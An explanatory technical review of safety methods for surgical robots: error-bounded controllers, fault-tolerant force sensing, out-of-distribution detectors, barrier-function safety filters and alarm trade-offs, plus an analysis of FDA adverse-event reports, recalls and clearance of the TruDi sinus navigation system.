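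The controller's margin has to cover errors in movement as well as measurement. Movement is modelled as x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where u is the commanded step and w is a disturbance of limited size that represents breathing and imperfect execution by the arm. Errors from successive steps add up, though feedback damps the older ones. The controller adds the limits on biases and disturbances in full, because these might all point the same way, but it adds the squares of random errors, because they partly cancel. Without the damping, four biases of 0.5 mm would add up to 2 mm, and four random errors with a spread of 0.4 mm to only 0.8 mm. Treating the random errors as a worst case too would make the margin much wider.

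The theorem has two parts. If a plan exists inside the smaller region at the start, one will exist at every later step. And at each step, the drill keeps within its limits with probability at least 1 − d. The second part only limits the risk at each step, but a surgeon cares about the whole operation. With a thousand steps, a failure probability of 0.001 per step guarantees nothing about the operation as a whole. If the total is bounded by adding the probabilities for each step, keeping it to at most 0.001 requires d = 0.000001, which increases the margin in the single-measurement example from 2.0 mm to 2.6 mm.

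### Results in simulation

The simulated operating room contained two robot arms and a patient model built from MRI data. The breathing movement came from a live pig, and the range of forces on the drill came from earlier drilling experiments. To obtain the error bounds, Ao and colleagues ran 100 simulated drillings, split them into stretches outside and inside the vertebra, and took the largest bias and spread in each. They then tested every controller on 100 runs with d = 0.01.

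The competitors included a controller that assumes normally distributed errors and the sub-Gaussian controller from the earlier theory paper, which assumes zero bias. A "robust" controller treats all errors as worst cases. Position control, which existing ultrasound-guided systems use, advances the drill at constant speed towards the estimated target.

| Controller | No breach of the pedicle's side | Side breach under 2 mm | Breakthrough at the far end | Runs inside predicted region, worst moment |
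|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded bias, sub-Gaussian | 34% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| The same with 3.3 images per second | 29% | 71% | 0% | 100% |
| Zero bias, sub-Gaussian | 34% | 66% | 0.11% | 84% |
| Normal errors | 34% | 66% | 4.39% | 23% |
| Position control | 9% | 79% | 6.47% | – |

The table omits the robust controller because its margin was so wide that the drill never reached the target. The last column explains most of the differences among the other controllers. Each predictive controller computes a region that should contain the drill at least 99% of the time. With the controller that assumes normally distributed errors, the drill was inside that region in only 23 of 100 runs at one point. Allowing for a bias corrected this, and no breakthroughs occurred.

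To keep its safety margin, the new controller stops the drill a little early, and the hole overlaps with the planned one by 73%, compared with 76% for the controller that assumes normal errors. It also does not help prevent breaches of the pedicle's side wall, which occur in two thirds of its results. All are under 2 mm, a size that surgeons commonly accept. The researchers' safety constraints allow such breaches, so a result can satisfy them even when the drill has left the bone.

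Even with no breakthroughs in a hundred runs, the failure rate could be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence. Ao and colleagues had tested the zero-bias version in a simpler surgical simulation and on a landing rocket whose disturbances grew sevenfold near the ground. At the worst moment of the rocket test, a region meant to contain 95% of cases contained 99% when calculated with the sub-Gaussian method and 64% when calculated by assuming a normal distribution. This is good evidence that the mathematics works for changing distributions when someone has measured the errors properly.

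### Whether the bound holds for the next patient

The guarantee assumes linear dynamics: each command moves the drill by the commanded amount plus a limited disturbance w. This is reasonable for slow drilling. If the drill skids on sloping bone or the patient coughs, w may exceed its limit, and the theorem does not apply at that moment. The simulation also moves the whole patient as one rigid body, so the vertebrae never shift relative to each other and the ultrasound probe never dents the tissue.

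The assumption about the error bound is more doubtful. Calibration and test runs came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not show whether b and s hold for another body. Even within one simulator, calibration can miss rare errors. If an error occurs in one run out of a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 calibration runs.

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision*, tested networks that mark bone in ultrasound images of children's wrists. The children came from the same region and similar clinics, but different people had scanned them in different years with two different handheld probes. Networks trained on images from one probe did poorly on images from the other. Extra training on unlabelled images from the second probe improved the overlap with the true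 bone by more than 6%. If a change of probe makes the network worse, b and s from the old probe are probably too small for the new one, and the controller would not detect the problem.

Later work has removed the restriction to linear dynamics but still needs a calibrated error bound. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) controls nonlinear systems from camera images and lets the error bound vary with the robot's position, so the robot can choose a route where it sees better. The researchers tested the method on a small wheeled robot and in four simulated tasks. It never broke a limit in three of the simulated tasks, but in the fourth, which involved a car, it did so in 1.6% of 750 runs. A likely reason is that the procedure for fitting the bound lets some errors exceed it in exchange for a smoother curve.

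Leeman and colleagues write that the bound is most reliable near its calibration data, and they recommend measuring it again in a new environment, which takes few samples. This is easy for a robot in a corridor but harder on the operating table, because recalibration requires the true position of the bone, which the ultrasound is supposed to find. A scan during the operation could provide that position, but it would add time and radiation exposure.

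Another safeguard is a sensor that does not share the ultrasound's errors. *Ex vivo breach detection using electrical conductivity during robotic pedicle drilling* (2026) describes a drilling robot with a probe that measures how well the surrounding tissue conducts electricity. Surgeons already use this sensor by hand. Because it measures the tissue at the drill instead of relying on an image, it can serve as a runtime monitor that warns of a breach even when the estimated position is wrong.

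### Measuring force with broken fibres

The margin calculation gives one limit for all readings, but a sensor can also supply an uncertainty with each reading, so the robot can ignore the doubtful ones. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, built such a sensor for the tip of a catheter-sized instrument. It contains eight fibre Bragg gratings, short stretches of optical fibre that each reflect one wavelength of light. Force stretches or compresses a grating and shifts the wavelength it reflects, and a neural network computes the force in three directions from the eight shifts.

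The fibres can break when the instrument bends. Each of the four fibres has two gratings, so a break usually disables two channels. Earlier designs kept a separate model for every combination of working channels, or 2⁸ − 1 = 255 models for eight channels. Sun and colleagues use a single network that receives the eight readings and a list of which are valid. During training they hid channels at random, up to seven at a time.

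On test forces of up to about 1 newton, the network's typical error was 0.0066 N with all channels working. With four channels lost, it was 0.0126 N, compared with 0.0154 N for the bank of 255 models. The same network trained without hiding any channels had an error of 0.13 N, ten times that of the full version. Most of the improvement came from training with the fault in advance, as with SRT-H's recovery demonstrations.

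For each force μ, the network also predicts a standard deviation σ. Its training penalises, for a true force y, the quantity

½(log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²).

The second term penalizes a large error with a small σ, while the first term discourages the network from reporting a large σ every time. This formula normally captures noise in the data, but because training also included missing channels, σ also grows when information is missing. With four channels lost, the correlation between σ and the actual error was 0.815. An ensemble, which compares the answers of several networks, did no better here and took five times as much computation.

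The robot can refuse any reading whose σ is above a threshold. With four channels lost and a permitted error of 0.02 N, the threshold decides how often the sensor answers and how far the answers can be trusted:

| Readings that the robot uses | Share of these within 0.02 N | Bad readings used, per 1,000 taken |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 98.5% | about 10 |
| 82% | 92.3% | about 63 |
| 100% | about 88% | about 120 |

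Sun and colleagues use the two thresholds to define three states. The robot works normally below the lower threshold, counts as degraded between the two, and stops above the upper one. The sensor takes 100 readings a second, so even the strictest setting lets through about one bad reading per second on average. A controller could handle these if they were scattered, since a single outlier is easy to filter.

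The largest errors probably cluster in a few combinations of lost channels. In seven of the 70 ways to lose four of the eight channels, the remaining gratings are not enough to distinguish all three force directions. The five worst combinations had errors of around 0.07 N, against a median of 0.01 N. A break therefore leaves the surgeon with either a fairly good sensor or a nearly useless one for the rest of the operation, and the averages in the table don't represent either case.

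The researchers also tried the sensor in a live pig, breaking fibres at the connector while it pressed along the liver to find an artificial tumour. The system stayed in its normal state with two channels lost, switched to degraded with four, and stopped with six. These responses came in the right order, but the paper gives no force errors for the pig, and the readings already swung widely with four channels lost.

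A broken fibre is also easy to recognise because the channel stops producing a signal, but a grating that gives a plausible but wrong value is not listed as invalid. When Sun and colleagues added a constant offset to the readings with four channels lost, the error rose from 0.0126 to 0.0313 N, above the permitted 0.02 N. The thresholds apply to only one sensor, and each new sensor needs its own calibration.

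### Keeping the instruments in view

*VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm to move a laparoscope, the camera that shows the surgeon the inside of the abdomen, so that the instruments stay within a circle of radius r in the image. The controller predicts its own error σ from past movements and plans with a smaller circle of radius r − βσ, where a larger β makes it more cautious. A control barrier function limits how quickly the instruments may approach the edge. Unlike the spine controller, this controller assumes normally distributed errors.

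In simulation, the instruments were visible 98.97% of the time with a fixed circle and 99.98% with the shrinking one. On a commercial Toumai surgical robot, with three small spheres on a surgical drape in place of lymph nodes, visibility was 99.92% over the whole task. A simpler controller that constantly re-centred the image kept the instruments in view 100% of the time on the first part of that task, but it moved the camera about twenty times as much, which made the picture shake. The margin let the camera rest until an instrument came near the edge. The normal assumption is easier to defend here than in spine surgery, because a surgeon who briefly loses sight of an instrument can stop moving it.

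## Robotic suturing that detects unfamiliar situations

Neither the spinal drill's controller nor SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, can recognise unfamiliar conditions and call the surgeon. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, propose a robot that checks before each movement whether its situation resembles its training, and returns control to the surgeon if it does not. A safety filter limits the movement in case the check misses something. They have tested the check and the filter only in a simulator, and neither intervened while the simulated robot was moving.

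### Learning to insert a needle

The task is one step of suturing. The simulated robot starts with a needle in its gripper, moves the tip to an entry point on a practice pad and pushes it in. The pad is in a new place each time. A program rather than a surgeon produced the training set of about 100 demonstrations. The program could read the exact positions of the needle and the entry point from the simulator, but the trained policy receives only the endoscope image and the arm's joint positions.

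Empleo and colleagues use a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded movement and the network learns to predict that noise. To act, the network starts from pure noise and subtracts the noise it predicts, repeating this a hundred times until a plausible movement remains. The movement covers eight time steps, of which the robot carries out four before predicting again from new images.

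Diffusion policies suit tasks that people solve in several ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will steer into the obstacle, but a diffusion policy will usually go around one side.

### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting values. Where the demonstrations determine the right movement, the networks should give similar answers. In unfamiliar scenes, training has not corrected their random differences, so their answers spread out. This spread measures missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

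Suppose four networks predict that the needle tip should advance by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 mm. The mean is 2.0 mm and the variance is 0.005 mm². In an unfamiliar scene, they might predict 2, −1, 4 and 1 mm. The mean is then 1.5 mm and the variance is 3.25 mm², 650 times as large as before. The robot follows the mean. Empleo and colleagues measure uncertainty by the largest absolute entry of the covariance matrix, which extends the variance to movements in several directions.

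To decide when a score is too high, they first run the policy in familiar scenes and record its scores. A likelihood-ratio test then divides the probability of a new score under the distribution of these recorded scores by its probability under the best-fitting alternative, and raises an alarm if the ratio is small. The significance level is 0.05, so the test should flag about one in twenty scores from familiar scenes. The formula includes a factor that can widen the distribution of recorded scores and make false alarms rarer, but the paper doesn't give its value.

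Disagreement can also have a harmless cause. If two networks plan a path to the left of an obstacle and two plan a path to the right, the score is high even though all four plans are good. But the mean of the four plans leads into the obstacle, so averaging can undo the main advantage of a diffusion policy. Empleo and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot reliably distinguish disagreement caused by several valid movements from disagreement caused by missing knowledge.

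Agreement among the networks can also be misleading, because they all learned from the same hundred demonstrations and may share a mistake. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but acceptable for testing a model beforehand or where safety requirements are low.

### A dropped needle, a moved camera and a moved pad

Empleo and colleagues tested the detector in 56 simulated runs. They let the policy continue after an alarm to see what it would do.

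| Disturbance | Runs | Response of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at step 8 | 12 | Alarm at step 30 |
| Camera at a poor angle | 8 | Alarm throughout |
| Pad moved repeatedly | 9 | Alarm only for abrupt or large moves |
| Pad moved after the needle went in | 27 | Alarm around step 70 |

The dropped needle is the most worrying case, because the robot continued its suturing motions for 22 steps without a needle. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the image changed too little to trigger the detector sooner, since the pad or the robot arm already hid most of the needle. The detector responds to changes in the image, and the size of those changes does not necessarily match the change in danger. A sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding anything would probably have caught the drop sooner.

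The table also makes the detector look better than it is, because for each disturbance Empleo and colleagues applied the test to the highest score among all the runs at each step. An alarm at step 30 may therefore mean that only one of the 12 runs had reached the threshold by then, while the others reached it later or never.

The paper does not report success rates, missed detections or false-alarm rates. It calls the policy robust because the policy kept trying to insert the needle after the camera or pad had moved, but it does not count how often the needle went in. Without that count, readers cannot tell whether the alarms raised at the poor camera angle were correct, since most were unnecessary if the policy usually succeeded there.

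### Checking the scan before using it

An earlier detector for eye surgery examines the sensor data instead of the proposed movement. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector, which is for a robot that guides an injection needle towards the retina. A probe in the needle sends light into the eye and records a depth profile about 700 times a second, and a neural network finds the retina in each profile. If the resulting distance is wrong, the robot could drive the needle into the retina.

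The detector combines ten successive profiles into a small image and passes it through a network that had learned from ordinary photographs. At each of nine stages, this network describes the image by a list of numbers f. From 334 normal scans, the researchers computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists, and they measure how unusual a new scan is by the Mahalanobis distance

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

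If a scan is described by a single number, d is how many standard deviations that number lies from the mean. The detector adds the nine distances and rejects the scan if the total exceeds a threshold.

The researchers recorded data from four ex vivo pig eyes and kept one eye for testing. They then corrupted up to 90% of 2,000 test scans with artificial faults such as noise, stripes and shifts. The distance error stayed almost constant when the detector removed suspicious scans. Removing scans based on the distance network's own uncertainty instead led to a larger error than removing none.

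They also trained a competing detector on four of the eight artificial faults. It did as well as the Mahalanobis detector in that test, but clearly worse on 258 real faulty scans and 258 normal ones, which suggests that artificial faults are a poor substitute for real ones in training. The Mahalanobis detector also made mistakes on the real scans, mostly in borderline cases. For example, it rejected some normal scans in which one retinal layer was unusually bright.

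In the test with artificial faults, the researchers set each detector to reject the same share of scans as were faulty. If 20% were faulty, it rejected the 20% with the highest scores. During surgery this share is unknown, so someone has to fix a threshold in advance, and a threshold that suits one eye may reject too many scans from another.

### How a control barrier function limits a movement

Since a detector can miss a fault or notice it too late, Empleo and colleagues add a safety filter that uses a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is at least 0 in the safe set and negative outside it. Let u be the commanded velocity and u₀ the velocity that the policy proposes. The filter picks the u that

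minimises |u − u₀|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·exp(−a·t), so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

If a needle tip is a distance s from a blood vessel and must stay at least 2 mm away, then h = s − 2 mm. When the tip approaches at speed v, h falls at the same speed, so the condition becomes v ≤ a·h. The next table uses a = 2 per second and a policy that proposes approaching at 6 mm/s.

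| Distance from vessel | h | Speed limit towards vessel | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 6 mm/s |
| 4 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm/s | 4 mm/s |
| 2.5 mm | 0.5 mm | 1 mm/s | 1 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm/s | 0 mm/s |

The filter changes only the part of the movement that points towards the vessel. If the policy also moves the tip at 3 mm/s parallel to the vessel, the filter leaves that motion unchanged.

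Suppose the robot overestimates the distance by 3 mm. When the tip touches the vessel, the robot's estimate is still 3 mm, so it computes h as 1 mm and the filter permits 2 mm/s. The robot stops only when its estimate reaches 2 mm, and by then the tip is 1 mm inside the vessel. Every step of the calculation is correct, and the logged values of h would include no violation. Subtracting an upper bound on the position error from h, as the spine controller does with its margin, restores the guarantee for errors within that bound.

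Such errors are common in cable-driven surgical robots. Empleo and colleagues point out that the research version of the da Vinci measures joint positions at the motors, so slack in the cables makes the calculated position of the instrument tip inaccurate. An ensemble may not detect these errors because the endoscope image can look normal.

The filter also has to run fast enough. At 4 mm from the vessel, the table permits 4 mm/s, so with one update per second the tip could reach the vessel before the next calculation. A hundred updates per second would limit the movement between calculations to 0.04 mm. The control loop in Empleo and colleagues' simulator could not run faster than once a second, so they applied the filter afterwards to a recorded movement. The real da Vinci research robot accepts at least a hundred commands a second, so the problem should be solvable.

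In that offline test, the safe set was an ellipsoid around the stitch, which should keep the robot from pulling the needle out and tearing the tissue. The recorded path left the ellipsoid, and the filtered path stayed inside. This confirms that the formula works on a path, but no tissue pulled back on the needle during the test. If the pad moves after the needle has gone in, as in the fourth disturbance, a fixed ellipsoid will be in the wrong place, and holding the needle there could cause the tear the filter is meant to prevent. The robot would have to track the tissue and move the ellipsoid with it.

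### Staying close to the demonstrations

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a filter of this type on a real robot. SSP stands for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy. A spatial constraint keeps the instrument out of no-go zones. A behavioural constraint keeps it within a distance r of the nearest state in the demonstrations, using the barrier function

b(s) = r² − |s − s_nearest|².

The state s is the instrument's position and orientation. The researchers need the behavioural constraint because their filter predicts the robot's movement with a network trained on those demonstrations, and its predictions may be wrong outside them. They also tighten both constraints by the largest prediction errors they measured.

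They tested the filter with three kinds of policy: a diffusion policy, a controller that follows a planned path, and a policy that learned by trial and error with guidance from demonstrations. They ran each combination 60 times in a simulator, with a sphere or cylinder as the no-go zone. The table shows selected results. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot completed the task without a collision.

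| Task and no-go zone | Policy | Collisions without and with filter | Safe successes without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle, cylinder | Trial and error | 98%, 0% | 0%, 87% |
| Picking up a needle, cylinder | Diffusion | 100%, 5% | 0%, 12% |
| Moving a block between pegs, sphere | Diffusion | 100%, 0% | 0%, 97% |
| Retrieving gauze, cylinder | Diffusion | 75%, 18% | 13%, 20% |
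| Reaching a needle, cylinder | Path following | 92%, 17% | 8%, 27% |

The filter reduced collisions in every case, but collisions still occurred in 18% of runs, which is inconsistent with the paper's theorem that a robot that starts safe stays safe. The proof assumes that the prediction error stays below its measured limit whenever the robot is close to the demonstrations, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

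The success rates were low because a filter can stop a policy from entering a forbidden zone without helping it find a way around. With the diffusion policy, the robot often avoided the cylinder but then failed to pick up the needle.

It is also unclear how much the behavioural constraint contributed, because the researchers did not test the filter without it. They set r to 0.5, which is a generous limit if positions are in metres, since the test paths were 0.30 to 0.75 m long. A much tighter limit might have left no permitted movement, because the no-go zones lay across the routes that the policies had learned.

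In this framework, a state counts as familiar based only on the instrument's position. If the robot drops the needle or the tissue starts to bleed, the instrument can still be exactly where it was in the demonstrations. The behavioural constraint therefore cannot replace a detector that examines the images.

On a real da Vinci research robot, the policy entered the no-go zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of ten with it. Ten trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, but the contrast leaves little doubt that the filter works. The researchers had entered the position and size of each zone beforehand. In a patient, the robot would have to find the vessel itself, and any error in locating it would weaken the guarantee, as in the 3 mm example. Hu and colleagues leave detecting no-go zones from images to future work.

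### Cutting a planned movement short

A robot can respond to a warning without calling the surgeon. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the warning to decide how much of a plan the robot should carry out before it uses new camera images. Their policy predicts a sequence of movements from camera images and a written instruction, and the robot executes up to 25 steps of that sequence without new images. If soft tissue slips during those steps, the robot continues with an outdated plan.

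Like a diffusion policy, the network starts from random numbers. The researchers run it twice, the second time with slightly altered numbers, and measure the distance δᵢ between the two plans at each step i. The robot stops following the plan at the first step where δᵢ exceeds a fixed limit or rises too sharply from δᵢ₋₁. It then takes new images and plans again. Only the smaller part of the network has to run twice, so this check takes less computation than an ensemble.

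On a real two-armed robot with practice materials, the gate raised the number of successes from 11 to 12 out of 20 trials (55% to 60%) for picking up a needle and passing it between the arms, and from 11 to 16 out of 20 (55% to 80%) for lifting and cutting soft material. If the gate had no effect, a gain of five or more successes would occur by chance in about 9% of such comparisons.

In a further test, cutting succeeded in four of ten runs when the robot always executed the full plan, six of ten with the best fixed number of steps and seven of ten with the gate. Much of the improvement therefore came from looking more often. The gate stopped plans earliest during cutting, after 17 steps on average in one trial, and let the robot complete nearly 24 steps while lifting. This makes sense because tissue shifts more during a cut.

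The gate has the same weakness as an ensemble, and it is probably worse because both plans come from one network. If that network confidently misreads the scene, the two plans will agree. New images won't help if the situation itself is unfamiliar. The robot then keeps replanning, and Su and colleagues include no rule to stop it and call the surgeon.

### Missed detections, false alarms and delay

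Lowering a detector's alarm threshold makes it miss fewer dangerous situations but raise more false alarms. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend specifying both error rates together, for example as the highest acceptable false-alarm rate at a required detection rate. Jungo and colleagues use AUROC, a measure that allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty scan scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC helps in selecting a detector, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how many alarms to expect.

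A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per check can still raise false alarms often. Suppose it makes ten independent checks a second, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. It then produces 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 false alarms per second, or one every 100 seconds on average. A stitch that takes one minute involves 600 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. To average only one false alarm per hour, the rate would have to be 1 in 36,000 checks.

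Successive video frames look almost the same, so checks on them are rarely independent and false alarms come in bursts. If each burst lasts ten checks, the same 0.1% false-alarm rate produces one burst about every 17 minutes, which is easier to tolerate. Developers should therefore report false alarms per hour of operation as well as per check. They should also do this when the threshold comes from a conformal method, which uses calibration data to limit the false-alarm rate.

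The third measure is delay, since an alarm can come too late to prevent an error. In the dropped-needle test, the detector eventually raised an alarm, but 22 steps too late to stop the robot from sewing without a needle. Waiting for several alarms in a row, a common way to reduce false alarms, increases the delay. Suppose that during a real fault, each check has an independent 30% chance of raising an alarm. If the first alarm comes after a third of a second on average, a needle moving at 6 mm/s travels 2 mm in that time. Three alarms in a row take about five seconds, and the needle travels 30 mm.

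None of the suturing and manipulation studies reports all three measures. To do so, researchers would need to record many faults, note when each began, and count each as one event. They would also need to record many hours of normal operation, which are just as important because they provide the false-alarm rate.

### What a surgeon can do with an alarm

With one false alarm every 100 seconds, a surgeon would have to take control 36 times an hour for no reason. If a dangerous situation occurs once an hour, fewer than 3% of the alarms are real, even if the monitor always detects it. The surgeon will probably start to dismiss alarms or switch the automation off. Each handover can also be risky, since the surgeon may have to take control of a needle that is halfway through the tissue.

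Taking over also takes time. If the surgeon needs two seconds to understand the scene and grasp the controls, a needle still moving at 6 mm/s travels 12 mm. The robot therefore needs a safe fallback until the surgeon has control. It can stop or back away if the needle hasn't entered the tissue, but once the needle is inside, the robot may have to follow the tissue's movement.

An uncertainty score shows that something is unusual but not what, and the right response depends on the cause. If the camera has moved, the surgeon can restore the view and let the robot continue, but if the robot has dropped the needle, the surgeon has to stop the task and find it. Separate checks for the view, the grip and the position of the tissue would make the alarm more useful than one overall score. A mild warning could make the robot slow down or plan again, as in the gate by Su and colleagues, so that only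 persistent or serious warnings interrupt the surgeon.

Empleo and colleagues suggest using the surgeon's corrections after an alarm as new training data, which would add examples where the policy lacks them. But retraining changes how much the networks disagree, so engineers would have to recalibrate the threshold and repeat the tests before the next operation.

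## Surgical navigation errors and how surgical robots are approved

Most of the surgical robots described so far are experimental, but hospitals already rely on surgical navigation systems, which are simpler and can make the same kind of error. A navigation system shows the surgeon on a screen where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient. It doesn't move anything itself, but if the displayed position is wrong, the surgeon may cut in the wrong place.

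Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) uses TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations, as its main case. TruDi's maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on the market. Before that change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

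In most of the injury cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients suffered strokes, allegedly after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued in Texas. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The other patient alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims because a court order protects the records.

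Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong.

### How TruDi locates an instrument

The FDA's summary of TruDi's third version, republished by the company Innolitics, describes how the system tracks instruments. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second, while a tracker on the patient's forehead compensates for head movement. The surgeon must also register the patient's head to a CT or MR scan, as with the bone-milling robot. The screen then shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

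Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* describes two AI features, TruSeg and TruPath, which help plan the operation and guide the surgeon. According to Reuters, the software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon selects. If this description is complete, machine learning adds outlines and routes to the map but does not calculate where the instrument is on it.

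A wrong tip position is therefore more likely to come from tracking, calibration or registration. The AI could still contribute to an injury, since a badly drawn route can lead a surgeon towards an artery even when the tip position is right. The update that introduced the AI may also have changed other parts of the software.

TruDi's specification allows an error of 2 mm RMS (root mean square), which is the square root of the average squared error. Individual errors can be larger. If they are normally distributed around zero with equal spread in all three directions, about 8% of readings will be more than 3 mm off. A system that always displays the instrument tip 2 mm too far to the left would also meet the specification.

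In the company's tests of the third version, the error was 0.55 mm on the bench and 1.2 mm in simulated operations. Errors seem to be larger in real operations. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) describes a study of TruDi 2.3 during routine surgery. The study's leader, the surgeon Citardi, says that registration should ideally be accurate to within 1 mm, but that navigation systems in practice seem to be off by more than 1.5 mm, and some surgeons report over 3 mm.

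### Counting reports without counting operations

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. This does not show that TruDi became nine times as dangerous. The reports come from a public database called MAUDE, and FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* rules out using them to evaluate rates, changes in rates over time or differences between devices.

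The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = operations × incidents per operation × share of incidents that someone reports.

The number of TruDi reports in MAUDE depends on how many operations surgeons perform, how often incidents occur per operation, and what share of incidents hospitals report. Only the incident rate measures danger, and MAUDE doesn't contain the other two figures. If surgeons performed five times as many TruDi operations after 2021, and hospitals reported twice the share of incidents, the count would rise tenfold without any change in the device. Several people may also report the same incident. But many incidents go unreported, so the true number could be higher than the database suggests.

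A report also does not establish the cause. Anyone who suspects a device played a part can file one, often before an engineer has examined the device.

Wrong positions are a common complaint about sinus navigation systems in general. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) counts 1,857 events in MAUDE reports on these systems from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 427 concerned imprecision, and 14 were leaks of cerebrospinal fluid. The odds of a leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems, although the 95% confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 74). Imprecise navigation could well cause leaks, but a surgeon who causes a leak also has more reason to check the display and report it as imprecise.

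To find out whether the AI matters, researchers would need to record every operation, including those without incident, and note whether the AI features were on. They could measure the distance between the displayed and true tip positions at known landmarks. Comparing these distances would take far fewer operations than comparing injuries, because every operation provides a measurement and very few end in a stroke.

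### Recalls for wrong tip positions

Recalls are better evidence of a fault because the manufacturer has acknowledged a specific problem. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a curette, a scraping instrument, whose tip appeared in the wrong place on the screen. RegDataLab's copies of FDA data include three other recalls: *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

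| Start of recall | Product | Units | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Wrong calibration |
| September 2023 | Navigation system with curette | 141 | Displayed tip position differs from the true one |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Wrong calibration |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapters | 1,198 | Possible inaccuracy with certain patient trackers |

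None of these records mentions AI. The FDA lists "Software Design Change" as the cause of the curette problem, and the others involve calibration or a mismatch between parts. The first recall began a month after Acclarent announced the AI features in October 2021, so some of the later reports may concern badly calibrated instruments. The recall may also have prompted hospitals to report more problems.

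These faults can produce a bias that is not visible on the display. The FDA advised surgeons to check for such errors by repeatedly touching a recognisable landmark with the instrument and comparing its true position with the displayed one, and to stop relying on the system if the two positions disagree and troubleshooting does not help (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2017).

Touching a landmark to check the display is simple and independent of the software, but it tests accuracy only at that point. If the registration is rotated by one degree around the landmark, the display is exact there but 1.7 mm off 10 cm away. Surgeons should check several landmarks, preferably close to the structures they want to avoid.

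Manufacturers could catch more of these faults by testing every supported combination of software, instrument and tracker, but just five software versions, 20 instruments and three trackers make 300 combinations. Robots with interchangeable tools have the same problem, and they may move the wrong tip into tissue before anyone looks at the screen.

### Three American routes to market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the middle-risk class that need a review go through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

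The FDA cleared TruDi's third version in July 2023, with the second version as its predicate, based on bench tests, software tests and simulated operations, without clinical data. The database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* lists the clearance as a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a manufacturer's own device, and gives a review time of 28 days. The new version added manual editing of the outlined anatomy and a 3D view of the path to the target, but the FDA's public summary doesn't mention machine learning.

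Bench tests are a reasonable way to measure magnetic tracking, but they show little about whether a neural network can outline the sinuses of a patient whose earlier operation removed the usual landmarks. To test that, the manufacturer would need scans of such patients and an expert's outline of the sinuses in each scan.

Manufacturers can release some updates without prior FDA review. The manufacturer decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and has to submit a new 510(k) only if it could. The software in the 2023 curette recall carried a clearance number from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the AI features.

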